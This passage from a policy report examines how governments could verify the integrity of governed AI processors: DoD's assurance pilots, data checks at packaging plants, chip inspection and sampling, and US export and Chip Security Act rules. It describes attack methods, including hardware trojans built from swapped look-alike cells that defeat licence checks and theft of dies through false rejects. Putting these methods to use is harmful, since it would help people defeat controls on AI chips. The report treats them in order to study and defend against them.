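The method grew out of work on a military chip for GPS receivers that use M-code, a stronger, encrypted signal that resists jamming and false signals. The receivers had to be small and use little power, which ruled out the processes available from accredited suppliers. The chip's managers spent more than two years getting access to a commercial process, partly by arranging to load the chip's sensitive functions after manufacture.

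According to Coleman's panel, more than 80% of the safeguards the managers offered instead of accreditation overlap with DoD's later draft requirements for the lowest level of quantifiable assurance. In 2022, a congressional committee cited the program as a reason for confidence in the method.

DoD required the program's contractors to hand over all their design information so that its laboratories could rebuild the design and verify it independently. But licences and confidentiality agreements for bought-in blocks hindered the handover, and the files arrived with critical blocks missing.

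The chip was still in design and verification in August 2023, so the program had not yet proved that commercial foundries can meet DoD's requirements, as the panel concluded it had. The managers had shown how to get permission to use a commercial foundry, but there were no production chips whose integrity anyone could judge.

### Three pilot chips

DoD's main trial of the method was Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), a program led by Microsoft and separate from the RAMP-C work with Intel. The pilot used three designs: a BAE Systems processor for spacecraft, a BAE chip that mixes digital and analogue circuits, and a Raytheon digital transceiver built as a chiplet, a small die meant to share a package with others. Intel made two of them on its Intel 16 process, and GlobalFoundries made the other on its 12LP process. Design began in November 2021, the finished designs went to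 the foundries in December 2022, and the foundries completed the wafers by May 2023.

The pilot tested only the lowest of the three levels of assurance that NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines for custom chips. Schneier's *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (2022) explains that the level depends on how badly the country would suffer if the whole system failed or an enemy subverted it, and on how critical the chip is to that system. The lowest level is for systems whose failure would weaken a government capability but leave the essential ones working. Chips that states rely on to verify one another's AI development would probably belong at a higher level, which the pilot did not test.

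The most encouraging result was that the companies already collected all the data DoD wanted except country of origin. Both foundries delivered what the reviewers asked for, and much of the extra work came from doing it for the first time. The reviewers also found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data.

The data was hard to use, though. Each company delivered it in a different format and with a different level of detail, and staff compiled much of it by hand. Reviewers mostly looked at one type of record at a time because matching several types by hand was very difficult. This is a serious limitation because an attacker may be able to make each record look plausible on its own.

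Restrictions on sharing proprietary data were a major barrier. Some licences allowed only named individuals to see a file, and some makers of design software required a confidentiality agreement before anyone could view their tools' output. The companies cooperated for three designs, but the panel doubted that the arrangement could grow without a new approach. DoD also had few people on the work, counting fewer than four full-time staff on its pilot programs, which included RAMP and a packaging program.

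The pilot showed that a buyer can obtain production data. It gave much weaker evidence that the buyer could use the data to catch an attacker. A Battelle team within the program and an independent MITRE team examined the work from an attacker's point of view, but the panel reported no detection rate from a trial with deliberately altered chips. DoD was still evaluating the manufacturing data when the panel reported in August 2023, so the firmest findings concern design.

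#### Packaging left out

The pilot followed each chip from design until the wafers left the foundry. It did not test packaging, which the panel rated a high risk to integrity. This is the largest gap in the evidence for a scheme to accredit packaging plants.

DoD has since listed three packaging efforts under its microelectronics program: State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP), STAMP and STEAM PIPE. SHIP, the best described, gives defence contractors access to commercial packaging and has them build smaller, lighter prototypes that use less power. DoD says its wider program applies quantifiable assurance from design to the delivery of the final package. But its account of the three efforts covers access and performance, and gives no results from data checks on a packaging line.

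### A missed deadline

Congress told the Department of Defense (DoD) to set security standards for its chip supply by 1 January 2021. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that DoD had plans, laboratories and funding but had missed the deadline. Officials blamed the pandemic, staff turnover and the transition's late start in July 2020. DoD's hardware laboratories could not handle all the requests for help, and the official in charge of microelectronics had no authority to decide which requests to handle first.

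More fundamentally, nobody had taken responsibility for analysing the threats. DoD wanted the NSA to do this as joint leader of the effort, but in April 2021 the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate declined because the agency could not expand its capacity in time. Reviewers who don't know which attacks are realistic can't easily tell which anomalies deserve attention. The RAMP reviewers later had to treat every threat as equally serious.

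DoD's inspector general recommended finding the NSA the resources to do the job or giving the job to another organisation. In its reply to the audit, DoD added another obstacle by saying it could not plan a transition until somebody had proved that the new method was at least as protective as the old one. A congressional committee objected in July 2022 that no security model can meet such a test, and asked the Air Force's chief scientist for an independent review.

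The committee had a point, because the rule favored the older method even though DoD had never proved how well accreditation protects chips either. But DoD could have compared the two methods by secretly altering some chips at an accredited plant and at a commercial one, and recording which changes each method caught.

### Trusting people or trusting data

Coleman's panel of 27 reported a year later that the trusted foundry relies on trusting people, while quantifiable assurance relies on trusting data. The panel called the choice between them a false dichotomy. DoD needs both, because the trusted foundry mainly protects secrets and quantifiable assurance mainly protects integrity.

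The panel's members included employees of Microsoft, Intel and Raytheon, all of which took part in the RAMP pilot. DMEA and GlobalFoundries briefed the panel but had no members on it. This membership may have favoured the newer method, although the panel was frank about the method's faults and said it was still at the prototype stage. Lewis had said three years earlier that the necessary technologies already existed.

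The panel's contrast between people and data is useful but overstated, because production data comes from machines that people at the plant maintain, and a supervisor who controls the records can make a stolen lot look normal. The panel acknowledged that either method can fail if the systems it relies on fail, such as security clearances or the handling of materials. The credibility of a site's data therefore depends partly on the site's controls.

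Accreditation also involves more data than the contrast suggests. The panel used "trusted foundry" for GlobalFoundries' service, which it thought assumed, without verifying, that good commercial practice protects integrity. But DMEA's wider program requires a packaging plant to keep a chain of custody, and a plant that matches incoming dies to outgoing packages is using records to check integrity. However, DMEA's assessors do not receive a steady supply of those records between visits.

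The panel's more helpful advice is that data checks add little in an old plant with little automation, because it produces too few records, and that vetted staff add little in the newest wafer plants. AI-chip packaging falls somewhere between, so both methods should be worth their cost there. Machines place the dies and measure the results, but people can still reach loose dies, rejected packages and the equipment that loads keys.

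#### Can anyone measure assurance?

The panel also rejected the name "quantifiable assurance", arguing that evidence can support confidence in a chip but nobody can measure that confidence. NDIA had been more hopeful in its paper, imagining models that would give a system a range of assurance scores and the probability that the true value lay within that range.

The panel is right about a chip as a whole, because the chance of an attack depends on an opponent who can study the checks and choose a way round them, and there are too few known attacks on chip factories to estimate a rate. But narrower claims can have numbers. In the earlier example of mislabelled dies, a random sample of 200 from the scrap bin had about a 99% chance of exposing the theft. That figure is useful, but it applies only to that kind of theft and only if nobody interferes with the sample.

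The panel preferred an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions. For a governed chip, the claim might be that every processor in a batch left the plant with its licence check permanently switched on. The evidence could be fuse readings from every chip, with a few hundred chips tested again elsewhere. One assumption would be that nobody had altered the software that reads the fuses. An auditor can challenge each part separately, which is hard to do with a single score.

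Glum, who defends accreditation, warned that reviewing every part after manufacture could delay a weapon by years. Yet Glum's plan for modernising the program has much in common with the panel's. It would use light-touch security procedures within automated commercial plants, set several tiers of trust, and extend accreditation to companies in more allied countries. By 2024 the two camps disagreed more about which method should come first than about whether to combine them.

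### The 2025 instruction

Department of Defense policy now includes both trusted suppliers and other methods. In 2022, department slides proposed using trusted suppliers where available and other methods where necessary, under a planned instruction. That instruction, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (Instruction 5200.50), took effect on 27 June 2025.

The instruction still requires DoD organisations to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. For their needs more generally, they may use accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance, another risk-based method that the head of the organisation approves, or a combination of these. Evidence-based assurance means justified confidence based on a logical, risk-informed evaluation of evidence supported by data. The new name avoids the panel's objection because it does not imply a measurement.

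An evaluation must consider how the program manages purchased designs, the chip's security features, test results, precautions against counterfeits, and whether the supplier is accredited. Accreditation therefore now counts as evidence as well as being an alternative to it. The list is open-ended but does not name factory records such as lot histories, and the instruction does not specify how much evidence is enough. The instruction leaves the procedures and criteria to DMEA, so DMEA now has a role in the method that some officials once hoped would replace its program.

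More detailed guidance followed on 25 August 2026, when the NSA and DoD's hardware laboratories published a catalogue of threats to custom chips and a set of practices for the lowest level of assurance. The catalogue sorts the threats into 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The guidance fills part of the gap the inspector general identified in 2022, but reports on the two higher levels are still to come.

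According to Rambus, which sells chips and security designs, a program using the guidance must still follow DoD's older rules by starting with accredited suppliers or asking for a waiver. If unaccredited suppliers do any of the work, the program should add checks on that work. The threats covered include tampering during testing, packaging, delivery and the loading of a chip's individual settings.

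The guidance mainly addresses single-die packages. Multi-chip packages, 3D packages and the firmware that runs on the chip are outside its primary scope. Leading AI processors are multi-chip packages, and their governance features may depend on firmware. Six years after DoD changed direction, its most detailed public guidance therefore only partly applies to governed AI chips.

### What an AI-chip packager could supply

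DoD also developed its method for custom and reprogrammable chips, and as of 2023 the method did not cover ordinary commercial parts. A scheme for AI processors would need its own list of required data. A packaging plant should be able to provide the following, much of which it probably already collects for quality control.

| Data from the plant | What it could reveal | Outside record to compare |
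|---|---|---|
| Time each lot spends at each machine | A delay, or a skipped or repeated step | Shipping times and the designer's schedule |
| Machine settings and changes to them | One lot treated differently | Settings approved before production |
| Images taken during assembly | A missing, extra or substituted part | The designer's drawings |
| Materials used and scrapped | Packages missing from the records | Deliveries of dies, memory and bases |
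| Raw electrical test readings | A weak or inactive governance circuit | The designer's own test results |
| Fuse readings and certificate logs | Wrong settings or surplus identities | The designer's registry |

The last column matters most, because a dishonest plant can invent its own records but not those of its suppliers and customers.

High volume would make these checks more powerful than they were for DoD. Suppose a plant packages lots of 1,000 and normally rejects 2%, or 20 packages. The number of rejects would typically vary by four or five per lot by chance, so a thief who added five false rejects to each lot would be hard to notice. Over 100 lots, the total would be 2,500 instead of 2,000, while chance would normally account for a difference of only about 44. Real yields vary more because one faulty machine can spoil many packages, but a steady excess of 500 should still be noticeable.

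Reviewers can detect theft from the reject rate only if they know what the rate would be without theft. If someone has been stealing good chips by marking them as rejects since production began, the usual rate will already include them. Comparing plants that package the same processor would help, as would retesting some of the rejects.

Confidentiality would be a bigger obstacle. TSMC would not want a foreign government, or a rival that also has accredited plants, to see its machine settings and yields. Instead of the settings themselves, the plant could send a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the settings file that changes whenever the file does. The reviewers would learn that someone had changed a setting without seeing what it was, and an inspector inside the plant could then look at the file. Test results could go to the chip's designer, who needs them anyway.

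The RAMP pilot suggests that the scheme should fix the format of every record before the first lot and automate the comparison. Speed matters even more for AI chips than for weapons, because DoD can recall a suspect part from its own stores, but a buyer who wanted processors without working controls would have no reason to return them. The plant should therefore hold each lot until the reviewers have compared its records and settled any serious questions.

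## Inspecting finished chips

The factory's guards and procedures would matter much less if a laboratory could open a delivered processor and confirm that every circuit matched the design. Researchers have come close to doing this with small chips made on older processes. On a leading AI processor, laboratories can check the package, the settings and small patches of the circuits, but nobody has publicly reported checking a whole die.

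### What each method can see

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical test | Wrong outputs, inactive features, wrong settings | A trojan whose trigger the test never supplies | Yes |
| X-ray imaging of the package | Missing or extra dies, bad solder joints | Transistors and the finest wiring | Yes |
| Acoustic imaging of the package | Gaps and layers that have come apart | Circuits | Usually |
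| Side-channel comparison | Unusual power use or radio emissions | Very small changes, and any change that the reference chip shares | Yes |
| Removing layers and imaging the circuits | Individual transistors and wires | Changes that leave the same shapes | No |

Electrical tests and simple side-channel comparisons are cheap enough to run on every chip. In a side-channel comparison, an engineer runs the same program on a suspect chip and a known good one and compares their power use. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, recommend doing both routinely but warn that an attacker can give a trojan a trigger so rare that realistic tests will never set it off. A side-channel comparison also needs a known good chip, which won't exist if someone altered the masks.

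Acoustic imaging sends ultrasound into the package, usually through water, and records the echoes from each boundary between materials. It can reveal a gap where someone opened the package and glued it shut again, though an ordinary manufacturing fault may look the same.

X-rays show more of the structure, but not the smallest parts. In *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026) scanned an NVIDIA P100, an older AI processor in a CoWoS package. At a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, the scan showed the solder bumps but not the fine wiring in the base under the dies. For a production line, where packages are large and time is short, they simulated a scanner with a resolution of about 7 micrometres. They chose a long distance between the X-ray source and the package to expose the method's limits, so a real line might do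 somewhat better.

X-rays taken at the factory are good enough to count the dies and memory stacks in every package. Ansari wants governed chips to show evidence of tampering, and a later inspector could look for it by comparing a chip with its factory X-ray. An X-ray would not expose a substitute die of the same size.

Newer instruments can inspect a working package by mapping the magnetic fields around its electric currents. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025) used a diamond sensor to do this on a stacked iPhone chip package. An electrical fault is easier to find this way than a trojan, because a dormant trojan may carry almost no current.

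### The red team and the blue team

A laboratory has to destroy a chip to see its circuits. The best-known public test of whether this exposes a trojan is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four real chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, with their layout files.

Digital chips consist mostly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation, with filler cells in the gaps between them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the red team altered the layout files because nobody could alter the finished chips. The red team made ten changes for each chip, of which four put a logic cell where there should have been filler and six replaced one logic cell with another. The blue team then had to find where the files and chips differed, without knowing where to look.

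The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible, and photographed it in thousands of overlapping tiles with a scanning electron microscope. Software lined up the images with the layout and compared the cells one by one.

| Process | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
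| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The 517 false alarms are few enough for a person to check each one. Dust and debris caused some of them, and on the 28 nm chip a speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells.

The result is encouraging for its time, but the red team placed its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. The study also assumed that the original design was free of trojans.

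#### Cells that look the same

Three years later, Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images. They compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and averaged many copies of each cell to remove noise. They found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the blue team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip because the software counted bright blemishes as vias.

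They also found a problem that better microscopes may not solve. In the 28 nm library, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns. Most of these pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. In simulation, swapping just two such cells in the layout of a small processor made it treat every program as having full privileges. A similar swap might make a governed AI chip treat an expired licence as valid.

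The remedy adds little area or power if the designer acts early. When the researchers barred the nine cell types in those pairs from the 28 nm design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A scheme for governed chips could reasonably require the same exclusion for the governance circuits, whatever it decided about factories.

### Newer processes and stacked dies

AI processors are made on processes much finer than 28 nm. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering and analysing circuit designs from hardware. Only four dealt with FinFETs, the upright transistors that chipmakers introduced around 2012 and that NVIDIA's current processors still use. None dealt with their successor, the gate-all-around transistor, which is already in production. The survey concludes that laboratories cannot properly verify chips made on current processes. It covers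 only published research, and intelligence agencies and commercial laboratories may be able to do more. However, a scheme that several governments have to trust could not easily rely on secret methods.

Microscopes can image the newest transistors. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors*, published in 2026, shows prototypes in near-atomic detail. Inspecting a whole AI processor this way is difficult because it has tens of billions of transistors.

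The blue team needed 36 hours to image slightly less than one square millimetre of a 28 nm chip. At that speed, one microscope would take almost three and a half years to cover a large AI die of 800 square millimetres. Chips made with newer processes have to be imaged more finely, and halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels. A laboratory could use many microscopes at once, but to check the connections it would also have to remove and image the wiring layers one at a time.

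X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many angles, could image a chip without peeling off its layers. The sharpest images come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nm on a piece of a commercial chip less than 5 micrometres across. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2023) describes a scan of a fragment, about 25 by 93 micrometres, of a 16 nm chip. The scan took 12.5 hours, and the main step of the standard reconstruction then took 362 hours on eight processors. An 800-square-millimetre die contains about 340,000 patches of that size, so at that rate scanning all of them on one instrument would take nearly 500 years.

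Laboratory machines are more accessible but resolve less detail. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, imaged a tiny region of a 130 nm chip at a resolution of 75 to 80 nm, compared with 300 nm to 1 micrometre for typical commercial machines. A new detector cut the scan from about 240 hours to just over ten, and they estimated that two hours would have been enough. The team had to thin the chip to a few micrometres first, so the customer could not have used it afterwards, although researchers often call X-ray tomography non-destructive. *BeST* (November 2026) tested a new reconstruction method on a region of a 40 nm microcontroller, also after thinning.

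Stacking complicates inspection further, because a laboratory has to separate the dies before it can image those in the middle, and may damage them in the process. Yahyaei and colleagues expect finer wiring and direct die-to-die bonds to make X-ray inspection harder too. Some new processes, including Intel's 18A, also put power wiring on the back of the die, the side the blue team looked through.

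#### Where AI helps

AI can take over much of the work of recognising wires, vias and cells in the images. According to Karadağ and colleagues, the main weakness is that a model trained on one chip often does badly on another, because shapes, materials and microscope settings differ. Researchers are trying to solve this with synthetic training images and general-purpose vision models. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) considers letting several organisations train a shared model, since removing layers and taking pictures costs too much for one organisation to build a good image collection alone.

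Karadağ and colleagues expect people to keep correcting the results by hand. AI is improving fast, so that forecast may not hold, but analysis was never the slowest step. On the 28 nm chip, the blue team's software ran for about four hours, while imaging took 36. AI could help more by working from fewer or noisier images, as researchers tried to do in the 2023 X-ray work.

A designer could help most by making the governance circuits easy to inspect. Ansari describes a proposal for up to 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip, each able to stop the chip on its own. An attacker would have to disable nearly all of them, so a laboratory that imaged a few randomly chosen blocks and the wires leading from them would probably detect the tampering, and the work would take days instead of years.

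### How many chips to open

Because the most thorough inspection destroys the chip, inspectors can open only a sample. Suppose someone has altered a share *p* of a large production run, and inspectors choose *n* chips at random and detect every alteration in them. The chance that all *n* chips are unaltered is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

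If one chip in 1,000 is altered, a sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of including an altered chip. The table shows how the required sample grows as the altered share falls.

| Share of chips altered | Sample for a 50% chance | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,995 processors would cost about $90 million. Imaging one square millimetre of each processor at the blue team's speed for 28 nm chips would take 12 microscopes about a year.

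In practice, laboratories also miss some alterations. If a laboratory recognises only 70% of the altered chips it opens, the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one at *p* = 0.1% rises to about 4,280. This assumes that misses are random, caused for example by a speck of dust. If the attacker swapped two cells that look identical, the laboratory will miss the change however many chips it opens.

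A change to the masks is the easiest kind to detect by sampling, because it appears in every chip made with them. In principle one chip is enough, though Karadağ and colleagues note that a laboratory needs several to get a perfect result, since preparing a sample often damages it. Inspectors could use scrap dies, because a die that failed wafer test has the same pattern as its neighbours. If they feared that the foundry had used a second set of masks for a few wafers, they could take one scrap die from every wafer, and the foundry would lose almost no sales.

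Sampling is a poor way to catch a few chips altered for one buyer. Suppose a plant makes 100,000 processors and a corrupt supervisor alters 100 of them for a customer who wants to evade the rules. If inspectors sample the whole run, the 0.1% row of the table applies. If they sample that customer's order of 1,000 instead, the altered share is 10%, and a sample of 29 will probably include an altered chip. But they would have to suspect the right customer and choose the chips themselves, because the customer could hand over only unaltered ones.

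The easiest way to alter a few chips is to change their settings, which inspectors can check without opening the chips. An independent laboratory, or the designer's activation service, could check the fuses and test the licence controls on every processor. A hidden change to the circuits of just 100 chips would take much more effort, such as making a separate set of masks or editing each chip with an ion beam.

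### Tracing parts and checking each layer

Another approach is to track each chip through production. Each chip would have an identity, and each company that handles it would add to its record, so a buyer could look up where it has been. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on this in January 2026, with speakers from cloud companies, carmakers and government.

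Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, report that participants broadly agreed that no company could solve the problem alone. But few wanted to replace their own tracking systems with a universal one, and participants were reluctant to reveal proprietary data. They were more willing to agree on common terms and ways for their systems to exchange records. Packages that combine dies from several companies made the matter more urgent, because a buyer has to trust a whole network of suppliers.

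There was no consensus on who should pay. In October 2025, SIA (2025), the US chipmakers' association, had already urged NIST to avoid even well-meaning efforts that could increase its members' compliance costs. Lightman and colleagues expect consumers to bear the cost eventually.

Progress has been slow. One group at the workshop proposed agreeing on a minimum set of data within six months and running a trial six months after that. In May, NIST planned to start work on a prototype within a couple of months and to hold a workshop on it, most probably in spring 2027. A scheme for AI processors could move faster because it would involve far fewer companies.

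Tracing helps against counterfeits and diverted parts, especially if each record is tied to the chip's cryptographic identity. But it doesn't reveal anything about a part's circuits, and it relies on every company to keep honest records.

At the same event, Effendi Leobandung of IBM presented a way to detect tampering during fabrication without destroying the chip, according to Andersen and colleagues. *Inspection and identification to enable secure chip processing*, an IBM patent by Leobandung and Haensch (2022), describes such a method. At several steps in production, one tool marks each die with an identity that is hard to copy and another inspects the dies. The plant then removes any tampered wafers.

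The advantage is that a layer is easy to see before the next one covers it, whereas a laboratory that receives the finished chip has to remove the layers above it. Inspecting every die would also avoid the sampling problem. But the inspection takes place inside the foundry, which would have to give up production time and let outsiders see its process. If the foundry's own staff run the tool, the buyer still has to trust them. Such inspection is closer to the production-data checks that DoD has tried than to a substitute for a trustworthy site.

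### What the site still has to prevent

Inspecting finished chips could provide some of the assurance that an accredited site offers. Testing every processor away from the plant would catch wrong settings and inactive licence controls, which would limit the harm a careless technician at the plant could do. Opening a few dies from each set of masks would deter a foundry from altering a whole production run, at least if the designer had kept the governance circuits small and avoided cells that look alike. This check is weakest for chips made on the newest processes, because no public study has shown that a laboratory would find such an alteration in them.

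Inspecting finished chips cannot detect theft, because stolen dies never reach the inspectors. In the earlier example, a thief who marked 420 good dies as scrap left 41,580 normal ones for packaging, and a laboratory could open every one of them without finding a fault. Inspection also cannot reveal that a key was copied, so the site still has to prevent both theft and key copying.

The samples also need protection, because a plant that knows which packages are going to the laboratory can make sure they are good ones. An inspector should therefore choose the samples at random after final test, seal them and send them by a route the plant does not control.

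## Who approves sites, and how far their approval is accepted

Somebody has to decide which sites are secure enough to handle governed chips. DMEA has the most experience with this, but its authority comes from DoD's power as a buyer. Instruction 5200.44 puts no duty on a packaging plant, so a plant that DMEA drops from its list loses only its orders from DoD.

TSMC and SPIL package AI processors for NVIDIA, whose customers are mostly cloud companies and AI developers, so neither packager would lose much by ignoring the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA). Congress could require private buyers or exporters to use DMEA-approved plants, but most of the plants that package these processors are in Taiwan, and DMEA's ownership rule would exclude the companies that own them. Export controls are the US laws that already apply to chips made abroad.

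### A list of approved packaging companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, claims authority over many foreign-made chips because their makers use American tools or software. Since January 2025 it has kept a list of approved packaging companies, set up in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). That rule is the closest existing one to an accreditation scheme for AI-chip packagers.

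The rule deals with customers who lie to foundries. A foundry knows roughly how many transistors are on each die it makes, but it may not know how many dies another company will put in one package. A front company could order modest-looking dies and then pay a packager to combine several of them with fast memory in one package.

BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packager that wants to ship a logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or finer process must presume that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres, and follow the licensing rules for such chips. The company can rebut the presumption in three ways:

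- A chip designer that BIS has approved or provisionally authorised states that the chip's performance is below the controlled level.
- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company packages the die and attests to the same thing.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The packager estimates the count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. On a process that fits 100 million per square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre die counts as 20 billion. A package with one such die passes, but two dies count as 40 billion and the presumption stands.

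An approved packager's statement is useful only for chips with too few transistors to be leading AI processors. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has 80 billion transistors, so no packager could honestly clear it this way. The processors that would carry governance features are controlled regardless of who packages them.

#### How a company gets approved

The first list had 24 packaging companies and 33 designers. The packagers included TSMC, Amkor, Intel, Samsung and SPIL's parent, ASE, but not KYEC, which tests chips for NVIDIA. BIS drew up the list itself by identifying companies that already handled such chips and had no headquarters or parent in an excluded country. It then vetted them with other agencies, using public information and other information available to the government.

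A company that wants to join must have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or have credible plans to. It gives BIS its addresses, its ownership, the advanced chips it expects to handle and its record-keeping methods, and agrees to let US officials inspect its premises. An interagency committee then considers the company's compliance with export controls, its business relationships and its ability to prevent the "misuse and diversion of computing resources". The committee also considers whether to visit the company before deciding. The company must report important changes, including a change of control, and BIS can suspend or revoke its listing.

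Every quarter, a foundry that makes controlled chips for provisionally authorised designers must tell BIS who the designers are, which chips it sold them and how many. It must also submit a form answering questions such as whether the customer lacks a website or has named a freight company as the final destination. Approved packagers must keep records but do not have to send quarterly reports, although BIS can require reports from a packager it is concerned about.

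None of these criteria covers background checks on staff, control of scrap or protection of signing keys. BIS also lists whole companies, whereas DMEA approves named services at one address. An approved packager could report every transistor count truthfully while an employee at one of its plants stole dies or copied keys. By listing a company, BIS vouches for its honesty about what a chip is, and a scheme for governed chips would need to assess each site's security separately.

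Parts of the rule would still be worth copying. A company that applies for a listing must accept on-site reviews, which is more access than DMEA could demand in Taiwan. BIS chose the first 24 packagers without applications, so it would have to ask them to accept reviews too. It could also add a security standard to the entry criteria and list approved addresses instead of companies.

#### What changed in 2026

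The rule is still in force, but BIS has amended it twice this year. In April, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gave designers until 31 December to apply for full approval, about eight months longer than before. Applicants can then keep their provisional status for 180 days. One reason for the extension was to give BIS more time to process applications, which suggests it may struggle to assess factories as well.

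The second change followed complaints that the rule left gaps. In June, two senators asked the administration to stop contract chipmakers from producing advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026). In November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) reduced the ways to rebut the presumption. It took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

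According to a Korean newspaper report, 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an attestation from a foundry or an approved packager no longer counts if the designer is based in, or has its ultimate parent in, a country of concern such as China or Russia. It also no longer counts if the designer is based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers now need approval themselves. The aim is to stop Chinese-owned front companies from splitting an AI chip into parts that each fall below the transistor limit. A packager could count each part correctly and still help the evasion. The list of approved packagers still has 24 names, six of them Korean.

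The November rule also reduced BIS's leverage over ordinary sales. Chips covered by the presumption originally needed a licence to go anywhere, as Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) confirmed in a correction that February. BIS has now dropped the worldwide requirement but kept licences for countries of concern and added the five countries above. If a processor is shipped from a plant in Taiwan to a data centre in Japan, there may be no licence for BIS to attach a packaging condition to. An accreditation scheme would need a new rule or law.

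### The Chip Security Act

The most likely new law is the Chip Security Act, which was still a bill on 5 December 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to, or moved within, a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable with the techniques available at enactment.

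A mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the location the customer declared for the chips. An earlier text, which the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August, would have required location verification specifically. The committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from that July, listed audits, pings and certifications by US companies that they still controlled their chips. The March version likewise leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department.

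The bill's audits take place at the data centre, and the quoted requirements do not mention the factory, so Commerce could meet them without approving any packaging plants. If it chose a hardware mechanism, though, it would depend on whoever provisioned the chips, and it might then have good reason to set rules for the sites where that happens. Processors bound for American data centres seem to fall outside the wording, which is a large gap if the aim is to govern AI development rather than stop smuggling.

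Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The operator of a packaging plant could do the same if they knew the date of its annual review.

The committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March, according to the action log in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, although Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

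Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. The Act looks likely to pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the wording could still change.

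### Private laboratories under a government rule

BIS already relies on private laboratories to check one kind of AI chip. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a company can apply to export processors of the NVIDIA H200's class from the United States to China if an independent laboratory tests every shipment first. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses a representative sample from each batch and confirms that the chips perform as the exporter described.

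The tests cover computing speed, memory and connections to other chips. They would not reveal a copied key or a hidden circuit. The exporter must also describe the physical security at the customer's site, but not at the plant that packaged the chips.

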